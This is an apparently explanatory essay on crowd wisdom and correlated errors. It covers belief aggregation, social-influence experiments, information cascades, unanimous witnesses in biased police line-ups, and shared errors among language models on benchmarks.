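The solution is 7/12, the prior in Prelec and colleagues' example. In general, the prior is an eigenvector of the matrix of average beliefs. An observer who only wants the right answer can ask for just a probability for each answer and the share of the crowd that holds one particular belief.

Libgober assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and draws evidence from the same source, but warns that real answers may easily contradict this. Suppose that half a crowd believes a claim at 25% and the other half at 75%, and each person expects 56% of the crowd to share their own belief. These predictions imply evidence so weak that it would move someone from 50% only to 37.5% or 62.5%. Such evidence can't produce beliefs of 25% and 75% from a shared prior, but it can if the doubters started at 36% and the believers at 64%.

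Once priors can differ in this way, however, any combination of beliefs and predictions will fit some set of priors. The answers above would also fit a crowd that had received no useful evidence and had disagreed from the start. An observer could distinguish this crowd from one with useful evidence by asking people what they would have believed if they had seen different evidence, but such questions are hard to answer.

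### When people reason from different models

Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) pointed out in an earlier version of their paper that PMBA requires people to know only what the average belief would be under each answer. This is less demanding than fully understanding each other's evidence, but it may still be too much to expect if people disagree about which facts matter.

Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, study people who each consider only some of the relevant factors. For example, one investor predicts a share price from a company's debts and profits, while another uses only past price movements. Each knows from a long record how often the price rises for every combination of the factors they consider, so their beliefs are well calibrated, but they wrongly treat all other factors as irrelevant.

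In an example from Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, the working version of the paper, two factors are each equally likely to be low or high, independently of each other. One analyst considers only the first factor and the other only the second:

| First factor | Second factor | True chance of the event | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 87.5% | 50% | 56.25% |
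| Low | High | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| High | Low | 25% | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| High | High | 87.5% | 56.25% | 50% |

The true chance is always outside the range of the two beliefs, so no weighted average of them can be right. The analysts don't change their minds when they hear each other's beliefs, because each thinks the other's belief is based on something irrelevant. Mailath and Samuelson prove that the true chance must sometimes fall outside the range of beliefs whenever people's models have no factors in common but together contain exactly the factors needed to determine the event.

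Suppose a large crowd contains equal numbers of both kinds of analyst, and each kind expects the other's belief to be 53.1%, its long-run average. If both factors are low or both are high, the two groups report 50% and 56.25%, with meta-predictions of 51.6% and 54.7%. PMBA's equations then imply an average belief of 76.6% if the event happens and 26.6% if not. The actual average is 53.1%, far from both, and PMBA chooses "yes" only because 53.1% is slightly closer to 76.6%. If one factor is low and the other high, everyone reports the same belief and the equations have no unique solution. The crowd violates the limit on correlation because everyone who considers a factor has seen the same value.

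An observer who knows which analyst is which can still work out both factors from their reports, because each row of the table has a different pair of beliefs. But she would need a record of past outcomes to learn that the event is likely when the factors match and unlikely when they don't.

Beliefs are more useful if people's models overlap. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, there are three factors, and the second determines whether the first or the third decides the event. One analyst considers the first two factors and the other considers the last two. One of them is always certain and right, while the other says 50%, so their average is always on the correct side of 50%. More generally, Mailath and Samuelson show that a large crowd's average will be close to the truth if people exchange beliefs, those beliefs reveal enough of their evidence, and nearly everyone's model includes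 the most important factors. This holds even if each person has seen very little of the evidence. People with poor models don't need to change their minds, because those with good models outnumber them.

People can also agree because their models use different factors that move together. Mailath and Samuelson imagine an economist who predicts an election from unemployment and inflation, and a political scientist who predicts it from whether voters think the country is on the right track. If these factors are strongly correlated, their forecasts will be similar, but both could overlook something that decides the election.

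Some evidence suggests that experts do keep to different models. Mailath and Samuelson cite research by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén on 75 professional forecasters who predicted US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014. The forecasters continued to disagree. They seemed to update their beliefs rationally, especially outside the financial crisis, but from different models.

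## Groups whose members hear each other's estimates

Most of the crowds described so far answered privately. Outside experiments, people usually hear others' opinions before giving their own, and their estimates then move closer together. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, measured how this affects a group's accuracy.

The experiment had 144 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, in 12 groups of 12. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (the answer is 198). The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated each answer five times. On two questions they learned nothing about each other's estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. Students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for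 an estimate within 10% of the truth and a smaller amount for one within 40%, with no reward for conforming.

Most first guesses were too low and a few were enormously too high. The plain average for murders was 838, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore did their analysis on logarithms. They found three effects when students saw other people's estimates:

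- The estimates converged, so the group's diversity (the variance of its estimates) fell sharply. The error of the group's average hardly changed. It fell slightly when students saw the plain average, probably because that average was usually far too high and pulled low guesses up towards the truth.
- The truth moved towards the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues gave a group 6 points if the truth lay between its sixth and seventh highest estimates, and 0 if it lay outside the range altogether. Seeing other estimates cost a group about one point.
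- The students became more confident than those who saw nothing, although their group was no more accurate.

### Better individuals in an unchanged group

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the data and found that the students' individual estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and said this was to be expected. As with probability forecasts, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their estimates. If the average stays the same and the variance falls, the individuals must improve on average.

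Suppose the true number is 100 and three people estimate 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, and their squared errors average 967. After seeing each other's estimates, they revise them to 100, 110 and 120. The average is still 110, but the squared errors now average 167. The true number, which matched the middle estimate before, now matches the lowest.

Farrell's result matters to people who will act on their own estimates, and they gain by listening to others. Lorenz and colleagues were concerned with an outside observer, who could have averaged the first estimates and gains nothing from the later ones. She may also trust the narrow range of the later estimates too much. The students had become more accurate, which justified some of their added confidence, but they learned this only after stating that confidence.

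Pilgrim and Becker (2024) checked how general this is in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, using 2,236 group estimates from six earlier papers. The diversity of estimates fell in 90% of cases. People who changed their estimate usually moved closer to the truth, and in most settings this held even when their group's average got worse.

Even an expert should give some weight to the group's average. If the expert's errors have variance s², the average's errors have variance g², and the two are independent, the expert's own estimate should get a weight of g²/(s² + g²). If s² is a quarter of g², the group's average should get a weight of 20%.

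### Who influences whom

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker 2018) describes an experiment by Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in which the group's average also improved. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked alone. The others were in networks of 40 and made three estimates each, seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to after the first and second. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections, while one randomly chosen person in each centralised network had far more than anyone else.

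In the 13 decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10%, and the error of its median by 12%. In the control groups, where people revised their estimates alone, individual error fell by only 3% and the group's accuracy did not change significantly.

The mean improved because the more accurate people changed their estimates less. This was true even after the researchers allowed for accurate people's tendency to start closer to their neighbours' average. People who hold to their estimates pull others towards them, so here the group's mean moved towards the truth. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (2023) reports the same pattern among clinicians. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas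 and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes that an observer rely more on people who resist influence.

In the centralised networks, the error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Averaged over all the networks, the error did not change reliably.

Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect an improvement of this size, and supports this with simulations based on their data. That is plausible, but the benefit also depends on accurate people being more stubborn. Becker notes that for yes-or-no questions, confidence seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is already right. Discussion could therefore strengthen the majority's mistake on the Philadelphia question. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* finds that a group's final accuracy depended strongly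 on how likely people were to answer a question confidently but wrongly. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) concludes from a simulation that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

### The effective number of agents

Correlated errors limit what an observer can gain by adding people. Suppose N people make errors that average zero and have variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

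σ²/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For independent people it would be σ²/N. The correlated group is therefore only as good as a smaller group of independent people, whose size is the effective number of agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Satopää and colleagues' formula for forecasters with overlapping information has the same form. When ρ is positive, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ:

| People | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
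|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people give about as much information as nine whose errors are unrelated, and the next nine hundred add the equivalent of less than one more. Finding people whose errors are unrelated helps much more. If the hundred came from ten unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 only inside each group, they would be equivalent to about 53.

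We can think of each person's error as the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the private parts but not the shared one, while the spread of answers to a single question reflects only the private parts. Suppose a hundred people make errors that have a typical size of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 with each other. An observer who judges from the spread and assumes independence would expect their average to be off by about 0.95, but it will typically be off by about 3.3.

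The effective number is easy to misread when the correlation comes from influence. If twelve independent students all adopt the average of their first estimates, their final errors are perfectly correlated, so the twelve count as one. But that one is as accurate as the average of twelve original estimates. A second student's final answer adds nothing because the first student's already contains everyone's information.

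What matters in this case is how much weight each first estimate ends up with. Becker uses a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, in which people repeatedly replace their estimate with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. The group's final average is then a weighted average of the first estimates. If those were independent and person i's has weight vᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, the final average is worth

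1 / Σvᵢ²

of the original estimates. Forty people with equal weights are worth 40. If one of them has half the weight and the other 39 share the rest, the group is worth about 3.9, which is why a centralised network's accuracy depends so much on the person in the middle.

### Majorities on misleading questions

Votes can be correlated even if nobody talks, because some questions mislead most people, as the low sun did at the junction. Suppose each voter has a 75% chance of being right on 80% of questions and a 30% chance on the other 20%, and voters' errors on any one question are independent. A single voter is then right 66% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3). If each voter had a 66% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 101 voters would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

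Here the majority of a very large group is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one, so it is right 80% of the time. With 3 voters the majority is right 72% of the time, with 11 it is right 79% of the time, and with 31 it is right 80.1% of the time. The figure for 31 is slightly higher than for a very large group because the majority occasionally gets a misleading question right by luck. Across all the questions, the correlation between one voter being right and another being right is 0.14, so any number of voters gives less information about the average accuracy than seven independent voters would.

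Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem for a symmetrical case where voters are right with probability p on easy questions and 1 − p on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of easy questions, and it rises steadily if more questions are easy than hard. They warn that this steady rise can fail without the symmetry. If voters are right 99% of the time on 60% of questions and 49% of the time on the rest, one voter is right 79% of the time, but the majority in a very large group is right only about 60% of the time because it gets nearly all the hard questions wrong.

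Other theorems set limits on how correlated votes can be for Condorcet's conclusion to hold. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between votes is small enough. The share of correct votes then settles close to the voters' average accuracy, as it does when votes are independent. In the example with misleading questions, the covariance stays the same however many people vote, so the share is 75% on some questions and 30% on others instead of settling at the average of 66%.

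Philip Boland studied voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right with probability p, and each voter copies the leader with probability f. When the leader is wrong, a share (1 − f)p of a large crowd is still right, which is a majority only if

f < 1 − 1/(2p)

In a huge crowd of voters who are each right 60% of the time, once more than one in six copy the leader, the majority always agrees with the leader and is therefore right 60% of the time.

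### Information cascades

People who decide one after another can end up copying each other even if they all reason correctly. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person in a queue has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. People announce "true" or "false" in turn. They hear the earlier announcements but not the signals behind them, and they follow their own signal if the evidence is balanced.

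The first person follows their signal, and so does the second. If both say "true", the third person knows of two signals for "true". Even if the third person's own signal points to "false", the odds still favor "true" by 7 to 3, so the third person says "true" either way. The fourth person knows this and learns nothing from the third's answer. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "true", as does everyone after that.

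However long the queue gets, its agreement rests on two signals, which give odds of 49 to 9 that it is right. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the process starts again with the next two, so a long queue is right about 84% of the time. A secret majority vote among five people would do nearly as well, and one among eleven would be right 92% of the time.

Each person in the queue is right to ignore their own signal, because following the others gives a better chance of being correct. But this deprives later people and the observer of the information in that signal. A cascade is also easy to break. Someone whose signal is right 90% of the time would trust it over the whole queue, because their signal has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the queue's evidence has a ratio of only 5.4.

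People can prevent this cascade by giving probabilities instead of saying "true" or "false". After two people have said "true", a third would give a probability of 93% with a signal for "true" and 70% with a signal for "false", so anyone who knows how reliable the signals are can work out which signal the third person had. If limited to "true" or "false", the third person would say "true" with either signal.

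Real crowds don't follow the model exactly, but *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues) tested a similar arrangement with 1,000 questions and more than 500,000 responses. Some participants saw the crowd's cumulative answer before giving their own, which in some cases led to herding and made the crowd less accurate.

### Where the correlation comes from

People's estimates can be correlated because they influenced each other, but also because they read the same source or learned the same things long before anyone asked the question. These causes call for different remedies, but an observer who sees only the reports may be unable to tell which are present.

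An observer can see influence directly if she collects opinions before and after people hear each other, as Lorenz and colleagues did. If she has only the final opinions, she can't tell whether people agreed from the start, changed their minds, or changed only their answers. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in which people conformed much less when they answered anonymously than when they could see each other. A secret ballot can remove this social pressure, but not the influence of what people have already heard.

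Agents who share a source have correlated opinions even if they never communicate. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors typically respond to one body of evidence, so the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict in 90% of trials, and each juror independently reads it correctly 70% of the time. The majority of a very large jury will nearly always choose the verdict the evidence points to, so it will be right about 90% of the time.

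An observer with the jurors' votes from thousands of trials could not discover this. The votes are independent given what the evidence indicates, so the method for three witnesses would fit them perfectly. But it would recover what the evidence indicated, not whether the defendant was guilty, so it would estimate each juror's accuracy at 70%, when the true figure is 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

An observer has a better chance of detecting a shared source if only some agents share it. Those agents will agree with each other more often than their agreement with everyone else would predict. With enough agents and questions, she can detect this excess agreement, as medical researchers try to do with dependent tests. She still won't know whether those agents copied each other or read the same newspaper.

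Shared background knowledge is harder to notice because it can affect everyone on every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives shared concepts and a shared methodology as examples. Such knowledge is often correct, in which case the harm comes from counting it once for every person who has it. When it is wrong, it produces a shared bias. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, the geometric mean of the first estimates was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. Six questions are too few to rule out chance, and nobody could have seen the pattern without knowing the true answers.

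The observer could measure both the shared bias and the correlation between errors by using some questions with known answers. To learn the cause, she has to ask people how they formed their opinions, or find others with different sources and training and see whether they agree.

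## A police line-up where every witness agrees

A shared bias can lead every agent to the same wrong answer. In the 1890s, London police showed line-ups that included Adolf Beck to 22 women who had been defrauded by the same man. According to Victoria University of Wellington, all 22 identified Beck, and the judge called the evidence of identity "absolutely overwhelming". Beck was the only man in the line-up with grey hair and a moustache. He spent five years in prison, and in 1904 a second jury convicted him on the testimony of five more women, days before police caught the real swindler.

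In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate that ten unanimous identifications can be weaker evidence than three if there is even a small chance that the line-up itself led every witness to the suspect.

### How a small chance of bias limits the evidence

In a line-up, police show a witness the suspect among several fillers, who are not under suspicion. Let p be the chance that a witness picks the suspect from a fair line-up if the suspect is guilty, and q the chance if the suspect is innocent. If n witnesses are independent, they all pick a guilty suspect with probability pⁿ and an innocent one with probability qⁿ.

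Now let c be the chance that something about the procedure makes every witness pick the suspect, guilty or not. The probability that all n agree is then (1 − c)pⁿ + c for a guilty suspect and (1 − c)qⁿ + c for an innocent one, so the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − c)pⁿ + c] / [(1 − c)qⁿ + c]

The investigator has to assess the witnesses jointly, as *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) recommends for related evidence. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each witness would treat the risk of error from the line-up as independent for each of them, even though they all saw the same line-up.

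Suppose c is 1%, p is 60% and q is 10%. For the last column, suppose also that the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up.

| Witnesses who all agree | Likelihood ratio with no bias | With a 1% chance of bias | Chance that the line-up was biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 5% |
| 3 | 216 | 20 | 9% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 14 | 13% |
| 5 | 7,776 | 8.7 | 21% |
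| 10 | 60 million | 1.6 | 77% |

Three witnesses would all pick an innocent suspect from a fair line-up only 0.1% of the time, so a unanimous wrong identification is more likely to come from the 1% chance of bias. A fourth witness leaves the chance of a unanimous wrong identification near 1% but lowers the chance that unbiased witnesses would all recognise a guilty suspect from about 22% to 13%, so the likelihood ratio falls. Roughly, one more witness helps only while qⁿ is larger than c(1 − p)/(p − q), which is 0.8% here. Adding witnesses beyond that point weakens the evidence, whereas ordinary correlated errors only make the effective number of agents level off as the group grows.

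The ratio falls towards 1 but never below it, so the news report *Statistics suggests that unanimous agreement in witnessed events* (2016) is wrong to suggest that the more witnesses agree, the more likely it is that police have the wrong person. After a very long run of identifications, the investigator's estimate of the probability of guilt would only return to the prior. It would end up somewhat above the prior if biased line-ups were more common for guilty suspects than for innocent ones.

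Kulak (2022) distinguishes general impairment, such as a poor view of the crime, from bias towards the suspect in particular. A poor view lowers p, but it doesn't belong in c because it doesn't give the witnesses a reason to choose the same person.

### The error rates

Gunn and colleagues take their error rates from a 1994 experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and then tried to pick the culprit out of a line-up. When the culprit was present, 48% of witnesses failed to make the correct identification, so p is 52%. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked someone. Gunn and colleagues assume that these witnesses chose at random among six people, which makes q 13.3%. They also assume that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time when the line-up is biased, and that half of all suspects are guilty.

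They report that confidence peaks at three witnesses if 1% of line-ups are biased, and at five if only one in ten thousand is. The other figures here follow from the same model:

| Share of line-ups that are biased | Witnesses at the peak | Probability of guilt at the peak | With ten witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 77% | 51% |
| 1% | 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 98.7% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 99.7% | 98% |

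At a bias rate of 1%, no number of unanimous witnesses gets the investigator to 95%.

### How much depends on independence

The statistician Andrew Gelman responded in a blog post also called *Too good to be true*. He found the mathematics interesting but suspected the conclusion was "leaning heavily on some independence assumption", and objected that the paper contained no data on police line-ups.

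The model allows for one shared cause of error, the biased line-up, but assumes that witnesses are otherwise independent. This makes unanimity without bias very rare. At p = 60%, ten witnesses would all recognise a guilty suspect only 0.6% of the time. Real witnesses to one crime share the same lighting and the same few seconds. Suppose that everyone gets a good view at half of all crimes (p = 90%) and a poor one at the other half (p = 30%), with q still 10% and c still 1%. The average p is still 60%, but the likelihood ratio now peaks at 35 for three witnesses and is still 18 for ten, compared with 1.6 for ten independent witnesses. Gelman was therefore right that the steep fall depends on independence. However the witnesses' successes are related, though, the ratio can never exceed 1/c, which is 100 here, so confidence is still limited.

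Differences between witnesses at the same crime matter only if the investigator knows about them. If some saw well and others badly but she can't tell which, each still has a 60% chance of recognising the culprit, and the original figures still apply. If she knows that a fourth witness would recognise the culprit 95% of the time, that witness's identification raises the ratio from 20 to 21. An identification by an ordinary fourth witness would lower it to 14.

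When every witness is that accurate, the ratio peaks at 81 with four witnesses and is still 60 with ten. If witnesses never miss a guilty suspect, the ratio never falls. Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, told Lawyers Weekly that a million people would all agree on which was the apple in a line-up of bananas and one apple. In the university's press release, *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), Abbott adds that witnesses should also agree if the suspect had held them hostage for a month.

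Gunn and colleagues give an example of this kind from cryptography. A common test for prime numbers always passes a prime and passes any other number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of a false pass to 2⁻¹²⁸. But they estimate the chance that a memory error alters the program over a month so that it passes everything at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. More rounds can't reduce the risk below that figure, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. The extra rounds don't make the result less trustworthy either, since a real prime would pass them all.

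The fall can also reverse if witnesses at a biased line-up are still slightly more likely to identify a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose they identify a guilty suspect 95% of the time and an innocent one 85% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, the ratio is 31 for three witnesses, about 5 for thirteen and 28 for thirty. When all thirty agree, the line-up is almost certainly biased, but the small difference between 95% and 85% compounds over enough witnesses to raise the ratio again.

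### Judges who all vote to convict

Gunn and colleagues connect their result to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea. According to the Talmud, if its judges unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, the defendant went free. Twenty-three judges heard most such cases, and a conviction needed at least 13 votes.

To model this, they borrow estimates that jurors err 25% of the time when the defendant is guilty and 14% of the time when the defendant is innocent. They assume that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased and half of defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is about 99% after 20 votes to convict, 79% after 22 and 59% after all 23. A few dissenting votes suggest that the trial was fair, because unbiased judges should sometimes disagree.

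This shows that such a rule could make sense, but is weak evidence about why it existed. The judges heard the same evidence and discussed it, so their votes were not independent, as Gunn and colleagues acknowledge. The Talmud's own explanation is that the court must wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. One reader of Gelman's blog argued that the passage is about staying open to new evidence and doesn't imply that a unanimous verdict is wrong.

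### How often real line-ups are biased

Gunn and colleagues suspected that their bias rates of 1% and below were too low. Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of bias in police lineups*, provide some of the data that Gelman found missing. They use mock witnesses, who never saw the crime. Each reads the real witness's description of the culprit, looks at the line-up and guesses who the suspect is. In a fair line-up of six, about one mock witness in six should pick the suspect.

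In 149 (41%) of 365 line-ups from eight US cities, mock witnesses picked the suspect significantly more often than chance would produce. This happened even though the police knew that researchers were collecting the data, and many had training in building fair line-ups. But the bias was usually far from total. In the biased line-ups from one sample of 190, between 25% and 79% of mock witnesses picked the suspect.

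When bias is common but partial, unlike the rare, overwhelming bias in Gunn and colleagues' model, an investigator should worry less about having too many witnesses than about how little each one adds. Suppose 40% of line-ups are biased, and witnesses who see one pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent one 50% of the time. If the rest are fair, with p = 60% and q = 10%, three agreeing witnesses give a likelihood ratio of 6.6, compared with 216 if every line-up were fair. A fourth raises it to 9.6, and it keeps rising as more witnesses agree.

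Biased line-ups also make it harder to tell the guilty from the innocent. In *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed 8,925 people a video of a crime whose culprit had a distinctive facial feature. Only the suspect had the feature in the unfair line-ups, while in the fair ones either everyone had it or the researchers had hidden it. People who saw the unfair line-ups were more willing to pick the suspect, markedly worse at telling culprits from innocent suspects, and less accurate at every level of confidence.

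The link is less clear for real witnesses. Across their 190 line-ups, Steblay and Wells found that bias scores did not predict whether the witness picked the suspect, a filler or nobody. But the format seemed to matter. When witnesses saw all the photos at once, 46% of suspect identifications came from biased line-ups, compared with 24% when they saw the photos one at a time.

Incomplete records can also make witnesses look unanimous when they weren't. Steblay and Wells cite a 2013 survey in which 37% of US police agencies admitted that they write no report when a witness fails to identify the suspect. Suppose ten witnesses see a fair line-up, three pick the suspect and only those three appear in the file. Based on the file alone, the likelihood ratio is 216. If we include the seven who didn't pick the suspect, the ratio is 216 × (0.4/0.9)⁷ = 0.74, which is slight evidence of innocence.

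### How jurors judge unanimous witnesses

Taylor (2021), in *The Number of Unanimous Witnesses who Identify a Suspect from a Lineup*, tested whether people allow for this. Mock jurors read about a crime, saw a line-up of eight, learned how many witnesses had identified one of its members, and then rated how likely that person was to be guilty. In a biased line-up, for example, only one man had a scar like the culprit's.

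They gave lower ratings when the line-up was biased, and even lower ratings if they had been warned about the bias. Two witnesses were more convincing than one, but only if the line-up was clearly fair. Having more than two witnesses made no significant difference. This is too cautious when the line-up is fair and the witnesses are independent, because a third identification should then multiply the odds of guilt several times.

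Things that should not matter also affected the jurors' ratings. They gave higher ratings when Taylor said the witnesses came forward in separate groups on different days. In some experiments, they learned after giving a rating that they had been told the wrong number of witnesses. They raised their ratings more when the number was corrected upward than they lowered them when it was corrected downward by the same amount. A prosecutor could therefore make the same identifications more persuasive by presenting them a few at a time.

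### Control questions

Adding witnesses to the same line-up cannot show whether it is biased, just as adding witnesses with the same blind spot cannot expose Nötzel and Swetly's "perfect conspiracy". Statistical models that rely only on witnesses' responses have the same problem. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* tests a model that infers how many suspects are guilty from whom witnesses pick and how confident they are. The model worked well for fair line-ups but overestimated guilt for biased ones, where witnesses chose the suspect too often and too confidently.

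To check for bias, the investigator needs to ask the witnesses a question to which she knows the answer. She could replace the suspect with an innocent stand-in who has the same conspicuous feature, as Colloff and colleagues did in half of their unfair line-ups. Witnesses responding to the feature will pick the stand-in too. With Gunn and colleagues' figures, a witness picks the stand-in 90% of the time if the line-up is biased and 13.3% if it is fair. If three witnesses who haven't yet seen the suspect all pick the stand-in, the chance of bias rises from 1% to 76%. If none of them does, it falls to about 0.002%. Ten unanimous identifications of the real suspect would then justify 99.6% confidence in guilt, compared with 59% without the test.

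One reader of Gelman's blog suggested first showing witnesses a line-up of varied people without the suspect and asking who looks most like the culprit. Witnesses who chose someone very different would not go on to the second line-up, which includes the suspect. This would screen out witnesses who remember little, but it wouldn't show whether the suspect stands out in the second line-up.

Mock witnesses are useful when every real witness has already seen the suspect, but the quality of their guesses depends on the description they receive. Steblay and Wells took 19 line-ups that came with brief descriptions and had low bias scores. When mock witnesses read the original descriptions, 11% picked the suspect, compared with 43% when they read fuller ones. The researchers had based the fuller descriptions on the suspects' photos, so the increase is partly circular, but it shows that mock witnesses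 given a short description can miss that a suspect stands out. Mock witnesses also can't detect hints from the officer in charge, which police can prevent by using an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is.

Police could also build a separate line-up for each witness, so that one badly chosen set of fillers doesn't affect them all. If each line-up has its own independent 1% chance of bias, three identifications have a likelihood ratio of about 170 instead of 20, and each further witness who agrees keeps raising it. *Multiple Lineup Identification Procedure* (Kalmet, 2009) describes earlier experiments that used separate line-ups for faces, bodies and voices. The more of these line-ups a person was picked from, the more likely that person was to be guilty.

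None of these methods removes a bias caused by the suspect's face. The real swindler in Beck's case looked like Beck, so some of the women might have picked him even from a line-up of grey-haired men with moustaches. They admitted their mistake only when police showed them the other man.

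## Crowds of language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and an observer can cheaply ask it thousands of questions. Models don't see each other's answers unless someone shows them, so researchers can exclude the influence that Lorenz and colleagues found among students. But companies train their models on much of the same text, using similar methods, so models can share errors without communicating, as jurors can when they all hear the same evidence.

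### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their data came from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face.

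Each Helm question has three wrong options, so if two models both got a question wrong and had picked at random, they would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

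Models from the same company agreed more, but on Helm only by about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect: in the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. One possible reason is that better models make fewer careless mistakes, so the questions they still miss tend to be those with a tempting wrong answer.

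A tempting wrong answer on each question could alone produce the 60%. Suppose that on every question, models that err independently of each other choose one particular wrong option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. Two models that err will then agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). The models share a bias toward the tempting answer, and a new model from another company would probably have it too.

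Shared errors also inflate grades when one model grades another, because the grader marks a mistake as correct if it makes the same one. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them, while the majority answer was right on 84.3%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

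The average model was right on 74.6% of the questions, and a majority vote of the 15 models did ten percentage points better. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, a gain of more than twenty points. The actual vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped an observer who didn't know which model to trust.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised rule recovers it. The 98.4% is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Manrique and colleagues tested only the majority vote, so their results don't rule out a better unsupervised method.

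No way of counting votes could have corrected the models' answers to some of the hardest questions. Two of the ten hardest referred to a government resolution that the models had not seen, and another probably depended on a court ruling issued after their training.

### Weighting models by agreement

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed unsupervised methods that could improve on the majority. They shuffle the K options of each question, so that the right answer is equally likely to be in any position. If the models' errors are independent given the right answer, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a model with accuracy x has the weight

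log((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

The expression inside the logarithm is a likelihood ratio. The model picks an option with probability x if that option is correct, and with probability (1 − x)/(K − 1) if it is wrong. With two options, the logarithm is the log-odds weight for voters of unequal skill.

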